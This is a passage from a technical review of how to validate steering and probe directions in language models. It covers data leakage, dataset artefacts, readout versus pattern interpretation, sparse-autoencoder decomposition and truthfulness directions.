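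Paraphrases can easily make a direction built from noise pass a held-out test. Suppose a dataset contains two wordings of each of 25 questions, one in the training data and the other in the test data. The differences between the positive and negative completions are pure noise across 4,096 independent entries, but the noise for the two wordings of a question has a correlation of 0.3. Because the direction contains 1/25 of each training difference, it ranks the positive completion above the negative one in more than 99% of the test pairs. If all wordings of a question are kept in the same fold, accuracy falls to 50%, the correct value for pure noise.

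Splitting a pair between training and test data usually causes the opposite error. If the positive completion is in the training data, whatever it shares with its partner becomes associated with the positive label, so the negative completion scores too high when it is tested. Both completions and all their paraphrases therefore belong in the same fold. Brain researchers have a similar rule for relatives. *The functional overlap between respiration and global signal and its behavioral relevance*, for example, kept identical twins on the same side of the split.

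That study also shows why the average over folds matters more than the best fold. Its two analyses reached correlations of 0.42 and 0.47 in their best test folds, but averaged only 0.10 and 0.21 across folds.

Tuning, such as choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy, can leak information too. If a useless direction at each of 32 layers is tested on 100 questions with two possible answers, each accuracy is 50% on average, with a standard error of 5 points. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 32 accuracies would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

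*Nested* cross-validation prevents this error. Within each training set, the researcher runs a second round of cross-validation to choose the layer, the steering strength and the number of components. The researcher then recomputes the direction from the whole training set with those settings and tests it once on the outer test fold.

### Leakage in research on depression

Drysdale and colleagues (2017) reported four biological subtypes of depression and used them to predict who would respond to magnetic brain stimulation. From about 35,000 measures of connectivity between brain regions in 220 patients, they selected the 178 most strongly correlated with symptoms. They ran CCA on these and grouped the patients by their scores. Their significance test did not account for having selected the measures using the same patients.

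In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) followed the procedure with 187 people who had depression, anxiety or both. They selected 150 of 37,675 connectivity measures and related them to 17 symptoms. For the permutation test, they shuffled the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times and repeated the selection each time. They also repeated the selection within each training set for cross-validation.

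| Result | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the data used for fitting | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average correlation in test folds | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| *p*-value from the standard formula | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| *p*-value from permutation | 0.64 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.99 was unremarkable for this procedure. With 187 people, 150 random variables explain on average 150/186, or 81%, of the variance in any symptom, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. Selecting the measures by their correlation with symptoms, and then choosing the best combination of symptoms, raises the correlation further. Leaving out a single person also changed the loadings substantially.

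This doesn't prove the original finding false. Dinga and colleagues used a different questionnaire and studied people with milder and more varied illness. Drysdale and colleagues also found similar symptom profiles for the subtypes in 92 further patients, which is indirect evidence of a real relationship. But the high correlations and the standard *p*-values were not good evidence for that relationship.

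The same mistake is easy to make in steering. A researcher might use all the pairs to find the attention heads that best separate true from false answers, then cross-validate only the direction within those heads, even though the choice of heads already depended on the test pairs.

In *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, Vieira, Bolton and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 psychiatric studies that used CCA or PLS. They rated 68% at high risk of bias because those studies tested only on the data used for fitting. In their own example, with 842 people and 16 variables, the CCA correlation fell from 0.28 in the fitting data to 0.21 in new people. They caution that even 0.21 may be misleading, because both groups went through the same recruitment and assessment.

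### Testing on another source

None of the three tests so far can separate *t* from *b*. If each difference is *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*, then sign flips detect *t* + *b*, both random halves estimate *t* + *b*, and every test fold contains *t* + *b*. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about detecting fake news. If an article's length predicts its label in both the 80% of the data used for training and the 20% used for testing, the test can't reveal the shortcut.

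*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing computes the direction from all the sources but one and tests it on the last. This helps because a different source may have a different *b*. In the length example, the target shift has magnitude 4 and the length shift has magnitude 3. Along the direction from this source, the average scores of its own positive and negative completions are 5 apart. For a second source with the same target shift, the separation depends on the artefact:

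| Artefact in the second source | Separation along the first source's direction |
|---|---|
| Same length imbalance | 5.0 |
| Unrelated artefact of the same size | 3.2 |
| Opposite length imbalance | 1.4 |

If the second source has an unrelated artefact and no target shift, the separation is zero. Another test is the dot product of the two sources' difference vectors. If their artefacts are unrelated, it is 4 × 4 = 16, the squared length of the target shift. Independent sampling errors don't bias it. If both sources have the same length imbalance, the dot product is 25, because the shared artefact adds 9.

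The test has revealed large gaps in research on detecting malicious prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear classifiers on activations from 18 datasets, most of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores above a random harmless one. (Two related datasets count as one in the leave-one-out results.)

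| Model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leaving one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The official test sets didn't reveal the problem either, because they came from the same sources as the training data. The AUC on them was 0.997 for Llama. A second classifier could identify the source of a prompt from Llama's activations 89% of the time, and when a dataset is entirely malicious, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. But this explained only part of the problem, since a gap of 12.5 points remained across five datasets that contained both malicious and non-malicious prompts.

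Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best identified the source. Performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify the source seem to overlap with those that identify malice, so removing the source directions can damage the malice directions.

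*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets, and the best classifier's average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.918. One nonlinear classifier's AUC averaged 0.844 within individual held-out datasets, but was only 0.747 when their scores were pooled. It could rank prompts within a dataset, but its scores weren't comparable between datasets. A direction used as a detector with one fixed threshold could fail in the same way.

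Both studies concern classifiers, so the gap may be larger or smaller for steering. A poor result on a new source is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the property differently there. Researchers who study truthfulness directions have to account for this possibility.

A good result is stronger evidence when the sources differ more. Fomin notes that the test understates the gap when datasets share a methodology. If the same language model wrote every source from similar instructions, leaving out one source may be little better than leaving out a random fold.

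### Examples where the artefact and the label conflict

Detecting an artefact common to every source requires examples that break the association, so somebody must first have thought of the artefact. For length, these examples are short true answers paired with long false ones. The direction separates ordinary pairs correctly, but it ranks the long false answers slightly above the short true ones.

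The entailment vector that Yuan and Vlachos studied failed a test of this kind when they applied it to items with the opposite correct label. Switching to the first principal component didn't help, as accuracy on those items still fell to 44.2%. Yuan and Vlachos suggest swapping the labels in the prompt template, which changes the answer word but keeps the logical relationship.

Simple baselines can show which conflicts to test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its trained classifiers with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions that have matching statistics. If length alone predicts the labels nearly as well as the activations do, an obvious next step is to test pairs with reversed lengths.

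### Agreement and separation among the pairs

Running a model at many steering strengths takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to predict from the pairs alone whether a direction will work. Braun and colleagues tested two measures. *Agreement* is the average cosine between each pair difference and the steering vector. *Separation* is the distance between the average positive and negative scores along the vector, divided by the spread of the scores. Datasets with higher values of either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

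In Braun's thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. These ratios correspond to typical cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25, or *s* = 0.33 and *s* below 0.07.

Agreement is biased upward in small samples because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. For pure noise, the typical cosine is 1/√*n*, which is 0.06 with 250 pairs and 0.20 with 25. With 25 pairs, noise alone could therefore produce about as much agreement as there is in some hard-to-steer datasets. Comparing each difference with the average of the others removes this bias.

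Separation can also mislead when it is measured on the activations used to fit the direction. Braun fitted LDA to 1,000 activations from each dataset and projected the same activations onto the resulting direction. The two sides separated completely even in a dataset that was hard to steer, but with so few activations, they normally would with random labels too. Separation along the LDA direction also did not correlate significantly with separation along the difference of means. Only a test on held-out pairs would show whether the LDA direction reflects a real difference between the two sides.

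The thesis also compares the effects of vectors from different types of prompt. Across datasets, their effects correlated above 0.8 for many combinations of prompt types, but across individual questions the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects while helping on different questions, which is a reason to compare results question by question.

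### What the signal-to-noise ratio can predict

Bhattarai and Alhanai linked steerability to a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared vector length divided by the within-class variance. They computed this ratio on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Their datasets included 26 on personas and attitudes, seven on safety and five on truthfulness.

The overall correlation of 0.76 held within each model, ranging from 0.69 to 0.82, and was still 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. On the truthfulness datasets, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. The vector's length alone predicted steerability poorly. On the persona datasets, its correlation with steerability was −0.03 and 0.12 for the two Llama models, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full ratio.

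These results support using the ratio to choose a layer or to decide whether a dataset is worth steering with. Bhattarai and Alhanai go further and suggest that the ratio predicts steerability because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction. Their evidence is the correlation of 0.91 in their simulation.

That correlation arises largely because the simulation had no artefacts, so sampling error was the main error. If the noise in the two completions is independent, the signal-to-noise ratio is the *s* of earlier formulas, and the squared cosine with the true direction is *ns*/(1 + *ns*). Because every run used 400 pairs, a higher ratio has to mean better recovery, apart from random variation.

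An artefact reverses the relationship, as in the length example. The next table keeps the target shift at 4, the total variance at 160 and the number of pairs at 250, and makes a perpendicular artefact larger:

| Artefact shift | Signal-to-noise ratio | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The worst direction has the highest ratio, so a researcher who used this ratio to choose between several versions of a dataset could pick the one with the largest artefact.

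The correlation with steerability in real models doesn't settle whether a direction is real or accidental, because the vector and the test questions come from the same dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai assigned the answer letters at random, which removes one artefact. But if correct options tend to be more cautious in one half of a dataset, they probably are in the other half too. A vector for caution would then have a high ratio and steer the test answers successfully. Bhattarai and Alhanai also acknowledge that an unknown third factor could cause both recovery and steerability.

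Steerability may be harder to predict when prompt formats differ. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used a different measure, the accessibility of a concept to a linear readout. Its correlation with steerability was only 0.18 across concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers. The *p*-value of 0.54 implies about 14 comparisons, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

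Raju found that measures of stability that don't use labels can be poor predictors of steerability. One such measure splits the entries of each sentence's vector into two halves and checks whether both give the same pattern of distances between sentences. On a standard set of film reviews, its correlation with steerability was about 0.10, while a measure that compared the distances with the sentiment labels reached 0.96. However, steerability here meant how much a classifier's accuracy dropped after a shift along that classifier's direction, and this drop is closely related to how well the labels separate.

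### A procedure for testing a steering direction

1. List the ways in which the two sides might differ, such as length, final token, answer letter, hedging and author. Count how often each feature occurs on each side, and check how well it predicts the labels on its own. Rebalance the pairs where possible.
2. Collect pairs from at least three sources with different authors and formats. Write a separate set of conflicting examples for the artefacts that remain, and keep it out of all tuning.
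3. Give every question an identifier that covers both completions and all paraphrases, and never divide a question between folds or halves.
4. Run the sign-flip test with 999 repetitions, including any selection of layers or components. If the *p*-value is above 0.05, collect more pairs before trying to steer.
5. Compute the average signed cosine *c* over 100 random splits into halves. A value of 0.82 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between the full direction and its limit, which is a reasonable minimum. If the pairs come from a few templates, split by template instead.
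6. Leave out each source in turn. Choose the layer, strength and number of components by cross-validation on the remaining sources, then test once on the source left out. For comparison, compute a direction from part of that source and test both directions on the rest of it.
7. In the same test, include random directions of equal length and a direction computed from the most suspicious artefact, such as long answers minus short ones. If the artefact's direction steers nearly as well, the result is weak evidence for the target property.
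8. Test on the conflicting examples, and report the share of questions that moved the wrong way as well as the average effect. If the direction follows the artefact, return to the first step and rebuild the pairs.

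## What the weights and loadings of a component mean

Researchers can still misread a direction that passes all of these tests. Its entries may be weights for measuring a property, or they may describe how activations change with the property, and the two sets of numbers can be very different. A large weight on an activation entry is therefore weak evidence that the entry is related to truthfulness.

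### Readouts and patterns

A *readout* is a vector *w* whose dot product with an activation *h*, *w · h*, estimates a property. A *pattern* is a vector *a* that describes how the activation changes when the property increases. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers against confusing the two. They pointed out that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that needed removing.

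They also showed how to convert a readout into its pattern. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

*a* = *Cw* / (*wᵀCw*)

The numerator is the covariance of each entry with the score, and the denominator is the variance of the score. Each entry of *a* is therefore the slope from regressing that activation entry on the score. The pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix times the readout.

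Suppose an activation has two entries, *x₁* = *s* + *d* and *x₂* = *d*. Here *s* is 1 for true completions and −1 for untrue ones, while *d* is 2 or −2 depending on the topic and is unrelated to truth. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers *s* exactly, so the best readout is *w* = (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although the second entry contains no information about truth and its weight only cancels the topic.

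The covariance matrix has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so the pattern is *Cw* = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly shows that truth affects only the first entry. The distinction between weights and pattern also matters for steering. Adding the weights (1, −1) to an activation raises *s* by 2 but also lowers *d* by 1, which changes the topic. Adding (2, 0), a multiple of the pattern, raises *s* by the same amount and leaves *d* unchanged.

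An irrelevant entry can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ only in the first variable, but the noise in the two variables is correlated. The best readout has weights (1, 2) and raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

They then simulated 100 datasets with 64 variables, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The recovered patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights of logistic classifiers correlated with it at only 0.44 without regularisation and at 0.65 or 0.76 with it, depending on the penalty. All the classifiers consistently put large weights on a group of variables that contained no signal. A stable, statistically significant weight can therefore belong to an irrelevant variable.

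### Probes, differences of means and loadings

A trained probe is a readout, and the difference of means is a pattern. For LDA, where *w* = *C*⁻¹*v*, multiplying *w* by *C* gives exactly the difference of means *v*. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such a classifier improves prediction but gives no information about the variables beyond their separate covariances with the label. For regularised and logistic probes, the pattern *Cw* only approximates the difference of means.

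A difference of means *v* can describe the average shift accurately and still be a poor detector. When a researcher uses *v* to score activations, it acts as a readout, and its pattern is *Cv* instead of *v*. In the earlier dataset with a noisy artefact, *v* was (1, 0.5) and *Cv* was about (0.56, 2.16), so scores along *v* mostly follow the second entry, where the noise is.

In PLS and CCA, weights are readouts and loadings are rescaled patterns. An entry's loading is its value in *Cw*, divided by the standard deviations of the entry and the score. With truth as the only label, the example with *s* and *d* gives these values:

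| | *x₁* | *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| PLS weight | 1 | 0 |
| PLS loading | 1 | 0.89 |
| CCA weight | 1 | −1 |
| CCA loading | 0.45 | 0 |

The PLS weights match the truth pattern because, with one label, they are the difference of means. But the PLS score is *x₁*, which contains the topic as well as truth, so *x₂* has a high loading. CCA uses a large weight on *x₂* to remove the topic from the score, which leaves *x₂* with a loading of zero.

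Loadings from small samples need particular caution. Helmer and colleagues found that PLS loadings were extremely stable even where their error was high, and that both PLS and CCA loadings resembled the dominant principal components. Multiplying by *C* makes this resemblance likely. If two uncorrelated entries have variances of 100 and 1, a readout of (0.1, 1) has the pattern (10, 1), so a small error in the first weight can dominate the pattern. Dividing by the standard deviations to get loadings reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

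Converting a readout into a pattern doesn't remove artefacts, because they also covary with the label. Haufe and colleagues note that data analysis can't distinguish a natural correlation between two processes from one that poor experimental design created.

### Why a component need not be a concept

PLS requires its components to be orthogonal. Léger and Chatelain explain that each variant needs some constraint of this kind to make successive directions identifiable. The constraint comes from the method, and there is no obvious reason why truthfulness and length should be perpendicular in a model. In the first example with four completions, the truth and length shifts were (4, 2) and (2, 4), which are 37 degrees apart, so no two perpendicular directions can match both. The components instead lay along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions of the sum and difference of the two shifts.

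Sampling error can also rotate components with similar singular values into each other. Suppose the true cross-covariance matrix has 3 and 2.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the components lie along the axes. An error of 0.05 in both off-diagonal entries turns them by 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal values were 3 and 1, the same error would turn them by only 1.4 degrees. When the other singular values are well separated from these two, the plane that the two components span remains stable, so a researcher can rely on the plane even without being able to interpret either direction in it.

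A component's sign is also arbitrary. This doesn't affect projection, which removes the same line either way. But adding a component with the wrong sign would make a model less truthful, so the researcher must use labelled examples to choose the sign.

Later components are less certain than the first. All the common PLS variants agree on the first component, but they subtract it in different ways, so they can disagree on the rest. Helmer and colleagues expect later components to need larger samples in every variant. Noise can also skew a component or duplicate it.

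### Naming a direction by tokens or examples

A quick way to name a direction is to take its dot product with the model's output vector for each vocabulary token and list the tokens with the highest products. This works best near the last layer, because the list leaves out the direction's effects through later layers. Even a random direction has some highest-ranking tokens, so the list needs to be compared with lists from random directions. Truthfulness may have no characteristic token, since the true answer is "Yes" to some questions and "No" to others.

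Researchers can also interpret a direction by reading the texts that score highest along it, but the result depends on which texts they search. In the earlier length example, truth raised the score by 3.2 and length raised it by 3.6. If a researcher searched only long answers, the top-scoring texts would be mostly true, and the direction would look like truthfulness. The same direction would look like length if they searched only true answers, because the top-scoring texts would then be mostly long.

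Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, recount that Bolukbasi and colleagues found this problem in 2021, when the apparent meaning of individual neurons changed with the dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore check their own labels by steering. They match the learned directions of sparse autoencoders, called features, to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then test whether strengthening a feature makes the model write about its tag. With these labels, the features steered much better than in an earlier benchmark, but not as well as a plain instruction in the prompt.

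A sparse autoencoder also contains both kinds of vector. Its encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those measurements. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason to use the decoder's directions, because the encoder's may include parts that cancel noise.

### Decomposing a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found that passing a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder and reading off its features gives misleading results. They computed a corrigibility vector as a difference of means from 340 pairs on Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with a published autoencoder.

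They then decomposed a vector of zeros for comparison. Four of its five strongest features were also among the steering vector's top five. The strongest had an activation of 89.06 for the zero vector and 95.04 for the steering vector, so nearly all of its activation for the steering vector was unrelated to corrigibility.

The cause is a constant that the encoder adds to each feature's score. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along this feature's direction, whatever the text, and the constant offsets it. Subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive examples removes this shared component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Scaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the missing component.

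The autoencoder also can't give a feature a negative value, although a difference between two activations often requires one. Of the features that were active on either side of the pairs, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side. The decomposition sets such features to zero and may give positive values to others instead. For example, one feature was active on negative completions but not on positive ones, so the steering vector had a negative component along it. The decomposition gave a positive value to a second feature that pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82), although this second feature was rarely active on either side.

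Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the results. The inputs are then ordinary activations and the difference can have negative values, but it includes the reconstruction errors of both decompositions.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead trains a small autoencoder on the differences themselves. The decoder has no constant term, so it rebuilds each difference entirely from the learned directions. A decrease in some property can have its own direction, which makes negative values unnecessary. To name a direction, a language model compares steered and unsteered responses and proposes a description. Another judge then scores how well steered responses to new instructions match that description.

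The method found components related to refusal in an "unsafe" vector, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. These components probably appear because the unsafe examples contain more requests that a model would normally refuse, which would make refusal an artefact of the prompts. However, the procedure keeps only directions that the judges consider relevant to the positive dataset. It could therefore discard an artefact that looks irrelevant, such as a difference in punctuation, even though that artefact remains in the steering vector.

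A feature with a clear meaning may also steer poorly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared autoencoders across several model sizes and designs, and reports a gap between their interpretability and their usefulness for steering.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Patterns describe how activations change with a label, but the effect of steering depends on how the model's output responds to the activations. The model's later layers may respond to only part of a steering vector, in which case the rest can't be identified from the output.

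*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* turns this into a proof. For a small steering strength *α*, the change in the token scores is approximately *αJv*. The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each token's score changes with each activation entry. If some vector *v₀* satisfies *Jv₀* = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v₀*) = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + *v₀* have the same effect. Any multiple of *v₀* works equally well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

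The paper assumes that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and that at least some changes to the activations affect the output. None of these assumptions guarantees that *v₀* exists. Language models usually have far more vocabulary tokens than activation entries, so *Jv₀* = 0 has more equations than unknowns. *J* also changes with the prompt, and *v₀* would have to satisfy the equations for every prompt.

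To show that such vectors exist, the paper estimates how many dimensions matter. It counts 57 to 63 of 4,096 for a Llama model and 116 to 139 of 2,048 for a Qwen model. It concludes that about 94% and 86% of the dimensions have no effect, but its formula gives roughly 98% and 93% for these counts. The published percentages match the result of dividing the counts by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

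The larger problem is that the counts come from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, not from *J*. Later layers may be very sensitive to a direction along which activations vary little. Also, with one activation per prompt, the covariance can't show variation in more than 199 dimensions, whatever the model. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't test whether the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

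The paper's behavioural tests used vectors computed from 50 pairs for each trait. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below the paper's threshold of 0.2. But the random vectors had a length of 1, while the formula for *v* doesn't fix its length, so the additions may have been relatively small. In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisier classifier scores.

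Another test used random vectors as long as *v* and measured the token scores directly. For truthfulness on Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 113 and adding the random vector moved them by another 118, so the random vector clearly affected the output.

The paper points out that adding a random vector to *v* changed the scores 27% to 53% less than replacing *v* with one. However, replacing *v* also removes its effect. If the effects of *v* and the random vector are perpendicular and equally large, the ratio of the first change to the second is 1/√2 = 0.71, by Pythagoras. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, so they are not evidence that perpendicular directions are unusually harmless.

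The paper also compared the difference of means with a principal component. For sentiment on Llama, their cosine was −0.54, but steering with them gave trait scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both steer weakly would also give similar scores, so the result is informative only if each has a large effect compared with no steering.

These tests support the claim that many vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that their outputs are identical. The activations and labels completely determine the difference of means, but we can't tell from behaviour alone which part of it causes the effect.

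### What successful steering shows

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested a direction that separates English from Chinese sentences. Adding it at layer 18 of a 24-layer Qwen model made 99.4% of the characters in the model's output Chinese. Random vectors of the same length produced only 2.7%, so the effect depended on the direction and not just the size of the change.

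Srivastav also removed the direction while the model was answering Chinese prompts. Removing it in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 89%, but removing it in the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. A direction can therefore be enough to change a behaviour in layers where the model doesn't depend on it, perhaps because other directions or later layers supply the same information.

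How success is measured also matters. Steering in the last layer produced almost entirely Chinese text, but the text often became repetitive, which a count of Chinese characters alone would not have shown.

Each kind of result supports a different conclusion:

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adding *v* increases the behaviour | Later layers respond to some part of *v* | The part is an artefact |
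| Random vectors of equal length do much less | The direction matters | The direction is an artefact |
| Removing *v* reduces the behaviour | The model relies on something along *v* for these prompts | The model relies on an artefact |
| The effect persists when a known artefact is reversed | That artefact doesn't explain the effect | Another artefact does |
| Unrelated behaviours stay the same | The effect is specific among the behaviours tested | Side effects occur elsewhere |

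Steering can also fail in a layer where the direction carries information. Srivastav found that early layers were hard to steer from English to Chinese, but this does not show that the direction carries no information there.

When steering succeeds, the change in score measures only the combined effect of the target property and the artefacts. Suppose a vector *v* = *t* + *b* raises a truthfulness score by 4 points, where *t* is the truth shift and *b* is a length shift. If the two effects are additive, truth could contribute all 4 points, or truth could contribute 1 and length 3. To separate them, a researcher can estimate *b* from long and short answers that are equally true, then steer once with *b* and once with *v* − *b*. If *b* raises the score by 3 points and *v* − *b* raises it by 1, length accounts for three quarters of the effect. The remaining point may come from truthfulness or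 from an unmeasured artefact.

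## What truthfulness directions capture

Directions computed from true and false statements carry information about truth. In larger models, a direction from one topic often classifies statements about another, and adding it can make a model label false statements as true. But the direction changes with the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the statement, and it works poorly on answers that a model changes to agree with a user. Most of the evidence comes from short factual statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", whereas steering sets usually pair a question with a true and a false answer, which makes artefacts more likely.

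### Failure on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell built one of the first truth classifiers, a small neural network trained to judge from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, training it on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. On scientific facts, which they had left out of the training data, it was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 37% to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53% to 60%.

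Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the network learned some feature that matches truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. They list properties that would have fitted the data about as well, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia".

### Transfer and intervention with differences of means

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to limit such features. Each of their main datasets used a single template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Several had a counterpart that reversed the meaning of the statements by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They read the activations at the closing full stop rather than at the last word, where the leading principal components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for example all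 those ending in "China".

In Llama 2 13B and 70B, directions found on one dataset often worked on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers using three methods, and with each method the probes classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two datasets share almost no wording, so wording is unlikely to explain the transfer.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect the model's output. The prompt contained two translation statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third without a label. When the third statement was false, they added a direction to the activations at its end and measured how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For true statements, they subtracted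 the direction instead.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
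| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means did far better than the logistic probe on the 13B model, but part of the gap may be due to its longer vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it moves the average false statement to the average true one, as measured along that probe's direction. This gives *v* itself for the difference of means and, for a logistic probe *w*, the projection of *v* onto *w*, which is shorter. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the logistic probe's vector is half as long as *v*.

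The direction in the last row came from non-factual text ending in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable, so its labels were unrelated to truth. It still moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70. On the translation statements, truth and the probability that the model assigns to the text correlate at 0.95, so this intervention can hardly show which of the two a direction captures.

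Better classification also didn't guarantee better steering. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations. But on the 13B model, it reduced the difference of means' effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising but don't explain it.

### A general direction and one that reverses

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failures on negated statements. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account amounts to an average activation of

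*μ* + *τg* + *τpr*

where *g* is a general truth direction and *r* is a direction whose relation to truth reverses with negation. The difference of means is then 2(*g* + *r*) for affirmative statements and 2(*g* − *r*) for negated ones. How well a direction from affirmative statements works on negated ones depends on the dot product

(*g* + *r*) · (*g* − *r*) = ‖*g*‖² − ‖*r*‖²

If *r* is longer than *g*, the direction ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would produce accuracies below 50% like those Levinstein and Herrmann found. If they are equally long, the direction can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If *g* is longer, the direction transfers to negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases within one model. In early layers, the city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions. In later layers, the directions were first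 at right angles and then aligned.

Balancing the dataset fixes this problem. If each side has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, *r* cancels in the formula and the difference of means is 2*g*.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that estimates both directions from simple statements, and a summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on such statements. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model lies after reading some context. The summary reports 95% accuracy on these, compared with 79% for logistic regression, while their conference slides give 93.8% for the classifier. A reader asked whether *g* might be a combination of other features and was told that the tests could not rule this out.

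### Unsupervised methods and prominent features

All of these methods need labels, so somebody has to know which statements are true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs none. For each question, it takes a pair of completions such as "Yes" and "No" and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

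The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both completions a probability near one half. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can make both terms of the objective zero. For any such feature, such as whether the question mentions an animal, let *f* be 1 if the question has it and 0 otherwise. Both terms are then zero when *p*⁺ = *f* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *f*. A linear probe may not be able to represent every such feature, but the objective does not favor truth among those it can represent.

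They then tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on film reviews with planted features. The usual task is to tell whether a review is positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on this task fell to 50%. A principal component and a clustering method both separated the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. CCS did the same, with perfect accuracy, in many of its 50 runs.

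The principal component came from the differences between the two completions in each pair. Both completions ended in the same planted word, so any constant shift caused by the word would have cancelled out. The word must therefore also have changed how the completions differed.

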